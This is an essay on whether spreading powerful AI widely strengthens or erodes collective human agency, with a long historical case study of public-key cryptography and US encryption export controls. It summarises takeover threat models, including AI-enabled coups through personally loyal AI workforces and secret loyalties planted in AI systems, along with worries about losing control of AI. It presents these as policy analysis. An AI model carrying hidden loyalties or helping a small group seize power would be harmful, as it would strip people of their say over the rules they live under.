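# Does distributing powerful AI widely strengthen or erode collective human agency?

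## The question, the rival claims and four tests

Collective human agency is people's joint ability to set, contest and revise the rules and outcomes they live under. People in artificial intelligence (AI) governance disagree about what happens to that ability when powerful AI spreads widely. One camp holds that giving everyone the technology spreads power. Its opponents answer that wide distribution arms attackers and provokes governments, or that it leaves the real decisions with whoever owns the computers. A very similar argument about encryption began in the 1970s, when methods of secret communication that governments had kept to themselves started to reach the public, and it has gone on long enough to have results.

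### Agency, access and control

Individual agency is easier to define than collective agency. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which an autonomous agent chooses its own goals and makes effective plans to achieve them. Swarup then lists six ways an adversary could reduce someone's agency: block their actions, spoil their planning, steer their desires, convince them that what they want is out of reach, damage their ability to form true beliefs, or rearrange the world so that only bad options remain. Tools extend agency by widening the range of things a person can do, and so the range of things worth wanting. A corrupted tool reduces it. For example, someone who invests on the advice of a biased assistant plans badly and may never notice.

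Collective agency is not the sum of individual agency. Everyone in a country could get a better tax adviser without anyone gaining more say over tax law.

Access means being able to use a capability, whether or not one can inspect, change or keep it. Control means being able to decide who may use it, on what terms, and when it is withdrawn. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat accessibility and control as a single factor. That is reasonable for estimating how easily people can misuse a system, but questions of power require separating the two, because one can grow without the other.

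Starlink, the satellite internet service, gives its subscribers access but no vote, even collectively, on price, coverage or disconnection. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that services like it had been crucial in keeping Ukraine connected during the war. Blockchain Commons, a group that works on digital infrastructure, agrees that Starlink expands human autonomy at present, but points out that a single corporation owns it.

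"Distributing AI" can mean at least three arrangements, and people often argue about it without saying which they have in mind:

- A developer can publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it, alter it and keep it. This is an open-weight model.
- A developer can keep the model on its own or a cloud company's computers and let people use it there, cheaply or for nothing. Under this hosted access the operator can monitor, limit or switch off anyone's use.
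- A developer can give the model first to selected users, usually defenders, and to the public later or in restricted form. This is staged release.

Corsi and colleagues contrast GPT-4 with BLOOM, another language model. OpenAI gave access to GPT-4 first to approved developers and then to more people, while BLOOM's makers published its weights and code.

None of the three amounts to a democratic decision. With hosted access, the operator decides. Open weights give each user control over a copy, but the developer alone chooses whether to publish, and afterwards no vote, court or change of mind can recall the copies. If collective agency includes the power to revise decisions, an irreversible release reduces it. Supporters of open models can fairly reply that a company or a government would hold any power of recall, and that they want nobody to have it.

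### Distribution as a safeguard

OpenAI began on this side of the argument. Its founding statement of December 2015 said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in copies from the same month, including those in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015). The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) ends at "as possible", without "safely". The omission matters because "safely" makes distribution conditional, and someone has to judge when the condition is met.

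OpenAI's position in 2026 is more detailed and more hedged. In *Our principles*, chief executive Altman (2026) says that either a handful of companies will hold future power or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and he prefers the latter. He explicitly distinguishes giving everyone access to AI from making key decisions about it through democratic processes instead of leaving them to the laboratories, but he does not describe any such process. He also says OpenAI can imagine periods when it would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. The Decoder noticed that the essay does not mention a varied field of competing providers. If decentralisation only means that many people use the product, OpenAI could supply all of them and still call the result decentralised.

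Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made a fuller argument but has wavered over it. In a 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", in part because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. By July 2025 he had become more cautious about what Meta would open. Meta's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, makes a balance of power the foundation of safety. Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer alongside the essay and promised to release the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

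The essay's central premise is that no single system can serve everyone, because people's values conflict, so safety has to come from many parties checking one another. It relies mainly on two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win bad cases, but if everyone had one, the merits would decide. Likewise, a lone owner of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to repair systems.

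The lawyer example is weaker than it looks. Meta plans to offer a free tier and auction additional computing power, so the richer litigant would presumably still have the better lawyer. Even if everyone had equally good lawyers, they would be more equal in court, but this would not change who writes the law, which is where collective agency is at stake. The hacking example depends on whether defenders repair vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them, and that can change with scale. Zuckerberg does not rely on equality here either. His essay says society must ensure that defenders, including law enforcement and the military, always have more power and resources than bad actors. That view is defensible, but in holding it he concedes that some central body keeps more power.

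In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepts that open models are important but objects that if everyone used Meta's designs, only Meta would benefit, even if the designs were fully open. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, asks in the same article why anyone thinks they could control something far more capable than themselves. Platformer similarly complains that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising these systems but hardly at all about people losing control of them. I think this objection about control counts against every version of the safeguard argument, because checks and balances between people depend on the AI doing what its holder wants.

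Buterin's version addresses more of the difficulties directly. *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It would speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, provided they do not depend on a central protector. Its strongest premise is the historical claim that free forms of government survive more readily where defence is easy. Buterin points to mountainous Switzerland and to the self-governing hill peoples of Zomia in Southeast Asia. The open Eurasian steppe is the contrary case. These examples are suggestive, though Buterin grants that Switzerland's political strategy mattered as well as its terrain.

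Spreading power without regard to defence is therefore no solution, as Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc*. In a world that favours attack, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as their protector and then keeps power permanently. Buterin also answers the objection that defences take decades to build while dangerous AI may be only a few years off. The first remedy is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do harm, which would push them to secure it. The stronger remedy is the ability to impose a "soft pause". Industrial AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin favours decentralisation but would accept this central control, which any one of the three bodies could trigger by withholding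 its signature, provided that it worked on all such chips at once and could not single out particular users.

Buterin was still arguing the point in December 2026, against "Plan C", which the writer Scott Alexander had discussed. Under that plan, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted actors and press for a worldwide halt. Buterin thinks such a closed race would create mistrust even among those laboratories. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists open model access, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight as the alternatives.

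### Distribution as a danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing worry its standard form in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Only a small number of people would want to use one, but with millions able to, a few would succeed.

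The hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states have limited capacity to prevent crime, no global authority can solve coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom examines much stronger preventive policing and global governance as ways out. In one scenario, everybody wears a device that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin quotes that scenario in his 2025 essay as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid, and adds that the centre is often itself the source of risk.

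*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay posted online, applies the worry directly to d/acc. It grants that some fields favour the defender, cryptography being the classic example, but argues that distributed defence has to work in every field because a single cheap technology of mass destruction is enough to defeat it. Even if monitoring and screening had largely solved the problem of engineered pandemics, the essay says, an attacker could start two at once, or move to mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which those defences would begin to fail. The essay claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and actors while the cost of attack grows linearly. It does not derive those rates, but it is plausible that defence costs grow faster, since an attacker needs only one route that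 the defender has failed to cover.

The essay concludes that a central authority must get the technology first and pass on filtered versions, which would still let ordinary people use, say, a superhuman medical researcher. It accepts that this would leave everyone else subject to a few rulers, but argues that this would probably be all right because even slightly altruistic rulers could afford to keep everyone comfortable. This argument is about welfare, and the arrangement it defends would give up almost all collective agency.

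A commenter under the essay disputes this step, arguing that some people also have an urge to dominate, which is often stronger than their altruism. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political weight when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and they would lose it if only large actors could threaten anyone. This history is very compressed, and the argument implies that cheap weapons are welcome, which few defenders of open AI would accept. Still, the commenter has found a gap in the essay, which does not explain why people with no means of resistance should expect their comfort to last.

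Another question is whether anyone could hold the technology back. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, observes that regulators have relied on frontier models needing huge, visible data centres. The paper cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If so, restriction at the frontier delays the spread of new capabilities, and keeping older ones scarce requires increasingly intrusive enforcement.

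### Monopoly as the greater danger

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the third position in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their strongest premise is that seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work removes the need for their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes: leaders could build an AI workforce loyal to them personally, someone could plant secret loyalties in systems that others then adopt, or a small group could keep the most useful capabilities for itself. The remedies include rules for how AI systems may behave, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities among several independent parties. Sharing capabilities in this way is much more limited than publishing the weights, so the coup argument supports dividing control among several powerful parties more directly than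 it supports giving everyone full access.

Buterin had described the same mechanism in 2023. At the time, OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep a whole country under control.

A monopoly on AI can matter even without a coup. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) borrows George Orwell's distinction between weapons like the tank, which favour despots because they are costly and complex, and weapons like the rifle, which are "inherently democratic". Stanley thought language models looked like tanks in 2022, but was less sure by 2025, when there were more developers and smaller models that run locally. In the worst case, everyone uses models from a few firms, which can then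 filter what people learn, watch what they ask and exclude anyone they choose. None of that requires further technical progress. Others fear a slower loss, often called gradual disempowerment, in which people hand decisions to AI bit by bit.

Stanley also cautions that design can reverse a technology's natural tendency, a point that applies to all these analogies. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but manufacturers can build copiers that mark each page so that investigators can trace the machine.

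### Why ciphers favour the defender

Even the critics of distributed defence make an exception for cryptography, where the defender's advantage comes from the length of the key. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a secret number, and its length is the number of binary digits, or bits, it contains. One bit allows two keys, two bits allow four, and n bits allow 2^n. An attacker who knows the cipher but has no shortcut must try the keys one after another, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work.

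A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all takes about 1,100 seconds, or 18 minutes. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even at a trillion guesses a second, trying them all takes 3.4 × 10^26 seconds, which is about 10^19 years, or nearly a billion times the age of the universe. On average the attacker finds the right key halfway through, which is still far too long. A machine a thousand times faster lets the attacker search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024, and the defender can add ten bits with almost no extra computation.

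With a strong cipher, the exponential burden falls on the attacker, not on defenders as the critic of d/acc expects. Giving everyone such a cipher can therefore make everyone safer from eavesdroppers, even those who have the same cipher and far more money.

The arithmetic covers only guessing. Attackers also search for flaws in the mathematics, steal keys, or break into a phone that holds the unscrambled message. Public-key methods, which let strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key, need much longer keys because some attacks on them are faster than guessing. A cipher protects a conversation but gives the people in it no say over the network that carries it.

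### Four tests

The rival claims rest on different factual premises, so it is possible to check them against what happened when particular capabilities spread. The history of encryption supplies four such cases and AI since 2023 another five. Four tests apply to each:

1. Who could use the capability? This means actual use, with the skill, money and hardware it took, which may be much narrower than legal permission.
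2. Did it favour attackers or defenders once both sides had it? Bostrom and Buterin both need an answer to this, and it may differ between fields or change over time.
3. How did states respond? They may ban, license, adopt or monopolise a capability, and a capability that is harmless in itself can still provoke a response that costs people freedom.
4. Who could set the terms afterwards? The answer has to name someone who could change the rules, raise the price or withdraw the capability, and say whether the people affected could contest it.

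If a case does well on the first three tests but badly on the last, the last should count most in judging collective agency, because only that test measures whether people have a say over the rules.

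## Public-key cryptography leaves the secret agencies, 1970 to 1982

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver by a route nobody else could watch. Governments used couriers, but businesses and private citizens mostly did without. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, kept the strongest American methods classified.

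In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed that this arrangement would suit computer networks badly. Every pair of users needs its own key, so n users need (n² − n)/2 keys. A hundred users need 4,950 keys, and a million need about 500 billion. Diffie and Hellman also pointed out that strangers in business often need to talk privately and would be unlikely to delay their first conversation until a courier had delivered a key.

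### Agreeing on a secret in public

Their solution lets two people create a key by exchanging messages that anyone may read. It works with remainders. For instance, 5^6 is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The University of Texas' *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with these small numbers:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
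2. Alice picks a secret number, 6, works out the remainder of 5^6, and sends Bob the result, 8.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 15, works out the remainder of 5^15, and sends Alice the result, 19.
4. Alice raises 19 to the power 6 and takes the remainder, which is 2.
5. Bob raises 8 to the power 15 and takes the remainder, which is also 2.

Alice and Bob now share the key 2 without having sent it. Their results match because both calculated the remainder of 5^90 (6 × 15 = 90), in a different order. An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but has to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23 to get the key. This problem is called the discrete logarithm, and here it takes at most 22 tries. For a well-chosen prime 200 bits long, Diffie and Hellman estimated at most 400 multiplications for each of the users' calculations and about 10^30 operations for the eavesdropper. Two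 more bits would add four multiplications to each of the users' calculations and double the eavesdropper's work.

The advantage resembles the one that a longer key gives an ordinary cipher, but it is less certain because Diffie and Hellman could not prove that discrete logarithms are hard to find. They said that a quick way to find them would break their system. Researchers later found faster methods, and users moved to much longer primes.

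Alice also cannot tell from the exchange who is at the other end. Diffie and Hellman suggested a public directory listing each user's name and public number, and stressed that nobody must be able to tamper with it. Their method removed the need for a courier, but people would still have to trust whoever kept the directory.

The same paper described a more ambitious system, in which each person publishes one key for enciphering messages and keeps another secret for deciphering them. Diffie and Hellman had no practical way to do this. In *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977) supplied one, now known by their initials as RSA. The user multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n together with a number e. To send the user a message, written as a number M, anyone can calculate M^e and take the remainder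 on division by n. The user recovers M by raising that remainder to a secret power d and again taking the remainder on division by n. The user chooses d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33. The exponent e = 3 can be paired with d = 7, because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor n into its two primes can work out d, so the primes have to be large enough to make factoring n impractical.

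RSA also works in reverse, to produce digital signatures. If the user applies the secret power d to a message, anyone can check the result with the public numbers, but nobody else could have produced it. A signature can therefore help settle a dispute over who promised what, which is important for contracts and payments. A key shared by two people cannot do this, because either of them could have written any message authenticated with it.

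### Britain's secret version

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out most of this earlier. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the armed forces struggled to manage vast numbers of keys in the 1960s, and that everyone, Ellis included, thought secret communication was impossible without them. A wartime Bell Telephone report changed that view by proposing that the recipient of a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. Only the recipient could subtract the noise, because only they knew what it was. No key had to be sent in advance, provided that the recipient took part in the scrambling.

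In 1970 Ellis proved that the same was possible in principle for ordinary enciphered messages, but left the task of finding a practical method to better mathematicians. Clifford Cocks found a method that was essentially RSA in 1973. Malcolm Williamson wrote up a related scheme in January 1974 and later thought of a key exchange almost identical to Diffie and Hellman's.

Ellis defends the secrecy as normal for the profession, arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. The secrecy kept the ideas from the public for a while and hid GCHQ's part in them from historians for much longer. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, GCHQ began publishing the papers only in December 1997, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Ellis had died that November. But secrecy did not stop outsiders from having the same ideas.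 Diffie and Hellman published six years after Ellis's proof, and RSA appeared less than three and a half years after Cocks's paper.

The agencies also did not see how close the outside researchers were. Bomgardner reports in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, that Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. By 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, had concluded in a memorandum that the method was no longer secret. GCHQ could not claim credit without revealing its secret work. In a 1982 memo, Ellis described an evening in a Cheltenham pub when Diffie suddenly asked him how he had come to invent the method, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did".

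Open research also produced methods that GCHQ had not. Ellis says the agency had not anticipated a scheme by Hellman and Ralph Merkle based on the "knapsack" problem, though the scheme proved weak. In this account, he does not claim that GCHQ invented digital signatures.

### The letter and the secrecy orders

According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the US government feared that open publication might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, alert them to weaknesses in their own, or teach them something that endangered American codes. The government could not quickly replace those codes. Some of its equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030.

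In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University, received a letter from J. A. Meyer. Meyer warned that publishing work on encryption could break arms export regulations, which covered cryptography as a munition. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," Meyer wrote. The letter gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found that Meyer worked for the NSA. The regulations would matter more in the 1990s, when officials applied them to software.

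A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), the NSA's formerly top-secret history, supports that finding but makes it less reassuring. NSA staff were already looking for ways to keep cryptography from going public, and one option was to use the export rules. Meyer had been pushing for that option inside the agency before he decided to act without permission.

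The letter had identified Hellman's articles by journal issue, and he asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's then director, Bobby Ray Inman, describes the memo in which Hellman argued for publication. Hellman accepted that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War. But he wrote that businesses now needed to protect their computers, and that weak commercial encryption could itself endanger national security and even allow police-state surveillance, though he considered that a remote possibility.

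The lawyer, John Schwartz, thought publication was legal, though there was an argument that it was not. Hellman recalled Schwartz saying that Stanford would defend anyone who was prosecuted but could not pay their fine or go to jail for them. Two graduate students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. On Schwartz's advice, and after talking to their families, they let Hellman speak for them. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage at Cornell while he presented their work, and the government took no action.

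The government also used a more formal method, the secrecy order. That same month the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through a foundation to patent an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that disclosing the device's principles to anyone but federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein notes that the office gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October.

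Most inventors under secrecy orders were less fortunate. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted between 4,100 and 5,100 orders in force at any time over two decades, across all fields of invention. A defence agency could obtain an order just by stating its opinion that disclosure would harm national security, and the Patent Office could not overrule it. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Davida and the Seattle engineers had their orders lifted because people protested publicly, so their success is weak evidence of how inventors fared when their cases never reached the newspapers.

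### The argument over grants

Inman had become director the same month Meyer wrote his letter. Johnson says that a panel of senior staff gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade companies and academics to cooperate. The argument for doing nothing was that a public debate would draw attention to good encryption, especially in poorer countries that still used weak devices. Inman first sought a law. The draft would have created a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violations. It failed because both Congress and the Carter administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

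That left funding, much of which came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that supports basic research. Since 1977 the NSF had let the NSA comment on grant proposals in cryptography, but it kept the final decision and would not accept objections without an explanation. The NSA had reviewed and approved the proposal for the grant that funded Ronald Rivest's work on RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes a complaint in an internal history that the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Any control applied before research is done faces this serious difficulty, because reviewers have to recognise a discovery that nobody has yet made.

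The NSA pressed harder in 1980. Inman wrote to the NSF in July and August that new proposals by Leonard Adleman and by Rivest would probably produce results that would seriously harm national security if published openly. He suggested that both researchers ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman objected because he feared the work would be classified. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it check every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies would keep funding such research.

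The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on the condition that he report anything that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, refused the same wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment, and thought a formal requirement unnecessary. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had negotiated different terms. Wallerstein does not give the revised wording, but the episode shows that a university with enough standing could negotiate the conditions of a grant.

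### A review that nobody had to join

Persuasion worked better. Inman met the faculty at Berkeley, where for an hour neither side listened to the other. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked the professors what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about the danger. Johnson credits that question with starting a real discussion. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, asking for talks but warning that the government might still have to restrict the most sensitive work.

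The talks led to the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had obtained a security clearance for the work, so they accepted the need for some restraint as a working assumption.

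Under the scheme they recommended, an author could send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

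Davida alone voted against it, while Hellman voted in favour. Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also warned that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory, and that the NSA could cite the group's report to support wider controls. For academic papers, the worry about compulsion proved excessive. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the review was still voluntary, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that the scheme had no lasting chilling effect on research. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he remembered the system breaking down after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so fast.

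By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. These figures suggest that the review placed little burden on researchers. They are much weaker evidence that it protected anything, because authors chose whether to submit and the most important ideas were already in print.

The NSA was not satisfied either. Wallerstein reports that it feared a "blockbuster", a single paper with a radical breakthrough that could slip through and do serious damage. Since one such paper could cause the harm, the average of two papers in 46 is a poor measure of the risk. The risk would also grow as more people entered the field. Authors submitted papers to journals and to the agency at the same time, so a journal might publish before the agency had finished.

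Wallerstein also doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and was competent to judge the work, and few papers troubled it. In other fields the government would find it much harder to tell what a paper meant for national security.

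### The four tests in 1982

Knowledge of public-key cryptography spread much further than working protection did. Anyone with access to a good library could learn the new methods, and after *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the early days the only buyers of encryption apart from governments were drug dealers, and that even when good systems appeared there was "no demand". In a 1981 study for the Commerce Department, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, Walling, Parker and Wood still described public-key systems as an emerging potential.

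In theory, the methods clearly favoured defenders against eavesdropping. But the eavesdroppers included intelligence agencies whose work also protected people, so any gain in privacy could also reduce security. Inman later said that foreign governments and others had encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had expected, and Bomgardner writes that the agency continued to do its job successfully. Both judge from the NSA's perspective, and neither can count the messages the agency failed to read. So few people used the methods in 1982 that hardly anyone had tested the balance in practice.

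The British government stayed silent, while the American government tried one restraint after another. Its harsher measures fared badly in public. Reporters exposed the Meyer letter, protests led the government to lift two secrecy orders, and the draft law found no support. The voluntary review lasted, along with some influence over grants. Constitutional protection of speech, an independent funding agency and a university willing to pay for lawyers all helped the researchers.

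The NSA had lost control of the ideas, but it still helped set the terms for the products. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a shared-key cipher from IBM, for unclassified government use and recommended it to business. Corrigan-Gibbs found in declassified documents that the NSA had wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, which left 256 times fewer keys to search than 64 bits. Hellman and Diffie campaigned for a stronger standard and lost. The National Research Council adds that other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened the cipher against an attack that few outsiders knew about. Anyone could calculate how much security the shorter key gave up, and Johnson reports that academic critics in 1976 thought about $9 million could break the cipher. The improvement was much harder for users to see, because they would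 have had to know about the attack.

A few researchers decided to publish, and nobody could reverse that decision. The public had no say in it, just as it had no say in the length of the key. Hellman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that ego had prevailed, when the right course would have been to understand both sides first. Still, publication gave other people something to argue about. Congress held hearings, universities negotiated over the rules, and Davida could put a dissent on record. In Britain, where the same ideas had stayed secret, the public had not known there was a decision to contest.

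## Export controls on encryption and their collapse, 1991 to 2000

By 1982 anyone could read about public-key cryptography, but hardly anyone used it. Personal computers and the internet changed that over the next decade or so, because one programmer could now write an encryption program that strangers all over the world could copy for almost nothing. No American law stopped people from using such a program within the United States, so the government relied on its power over exports.

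### How a program became a munition

American export controls began as a wartime measure in 1917 and grew into a peacetime system after the Second World War. According to the National Research Council, a 1949 law let the executive branch decide which goods needed a licence, and largely exempted those decisions from public comment and judicial review. By the 1990s the Commerce Department kept a list of civilian goods with possible military uses, and the State Department kept the US Munitions List, for items "inherently military in character". Encryption appeared on both, but most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the Munitions List unless the State Department agreed to release them.

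The Munitions List included software capable of keeping information secret. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey quoted some of the list's other entries, which included tanks, gun carriers, body armour and radar. Because the cryptography entry was based on what a program could do and not on who used it, private email software was covered by the same law as this military equipment.

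Anyone unsure whether a product was a munition could ask the State Department for a ruling. Exporting a munition required a licence, and since 1989 the law had barred courts from reviewing a product's designation as a munition. The NSA had a strong advisory role in licensing. The rules also restricted technical information, and officials could treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

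The government said it restricted exports because strong encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from it. A 40-bit limit on keys addressed this concern because an agency with fast computers can try every key of that length. An American company that wanted foreign customers had to either make a weak version for export alongside its strong one or sell the weak version to everybody.

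Vendors also told the National Research Council that they had an incentive to keep their dissatisfaction private because they were at the mercy of the regulators, a statement Judge Betty Fletcher cited in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). A rule is hard to change when people are afraid to criticise it in public, so this fear reduced collective agency even where nobody was refused a licence.

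### PGP crosses the border

A 1991 Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that, if it had been made binding law, would have forced makers of secure communications equipment to build in a way for the government to read messages. Phil Zimmermann, a software developer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used public-key methods to protect email. In a declaration for the Bernstein lawsuit, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), he explained that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before using it became illegal, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely.

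In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls that he missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP. On 5 June 1991 he sent it to friends to distribute. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider whose users included political activists all over the world. Kelly Goen posted it to local bulletin boards around the country and to Usenet, a system of discussion groups copied between computers. Zimmermann asked Goen to mark the Usenet posting "US only" because he thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory and had little effect.

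Inman had seen no demand for encryption in the early days, but Zimmermann now had more offers of help than he could easily manage. By September 1992 volunteers from several countries had helped him write PGP 2.0, even though the export rules were supposed to keep such software from foreigners. The new version had stronger cryptography, ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten languages.

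Soon afterwards US Customs took an interest, and prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the law by allowing PGP to spread abroad. A federal grand jury met in San Jose, and prosecutors demanded his email records. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, he could communicate with his former overseas collaborators only through their lawyers. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reported that he consistently denied putting the software on the internet, which fits his later account of giving it to friends.

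In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) writes that he wanted PGP to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but could not say so at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. This is hard to reconcile with the "US only" label, unless he hoped foreigners would get the program but wanted to stay within the law himself.

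Meanwhile, PGP was also spreading abroad more slowly, as a printed book. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code, the program text that programmers read and write, as a $55 book. Zimmermann admitted in the *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that it was mostly "boring source code", and said he had civil liberties reasons for printing it. The press had asked the State Department in January whether it could export the book, and the foreword included a warning that the department had not given permission. That September, Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, told an activists' mailing list that foreign bookshops were stocking it anyway. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described how to rebuild the program by scanning the pages and converting the images back into text.

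Activists did the same with a later version in 1997. They bought 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages of code and took them to Norway, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. This was very laborious, but they only had to do it once for each version.

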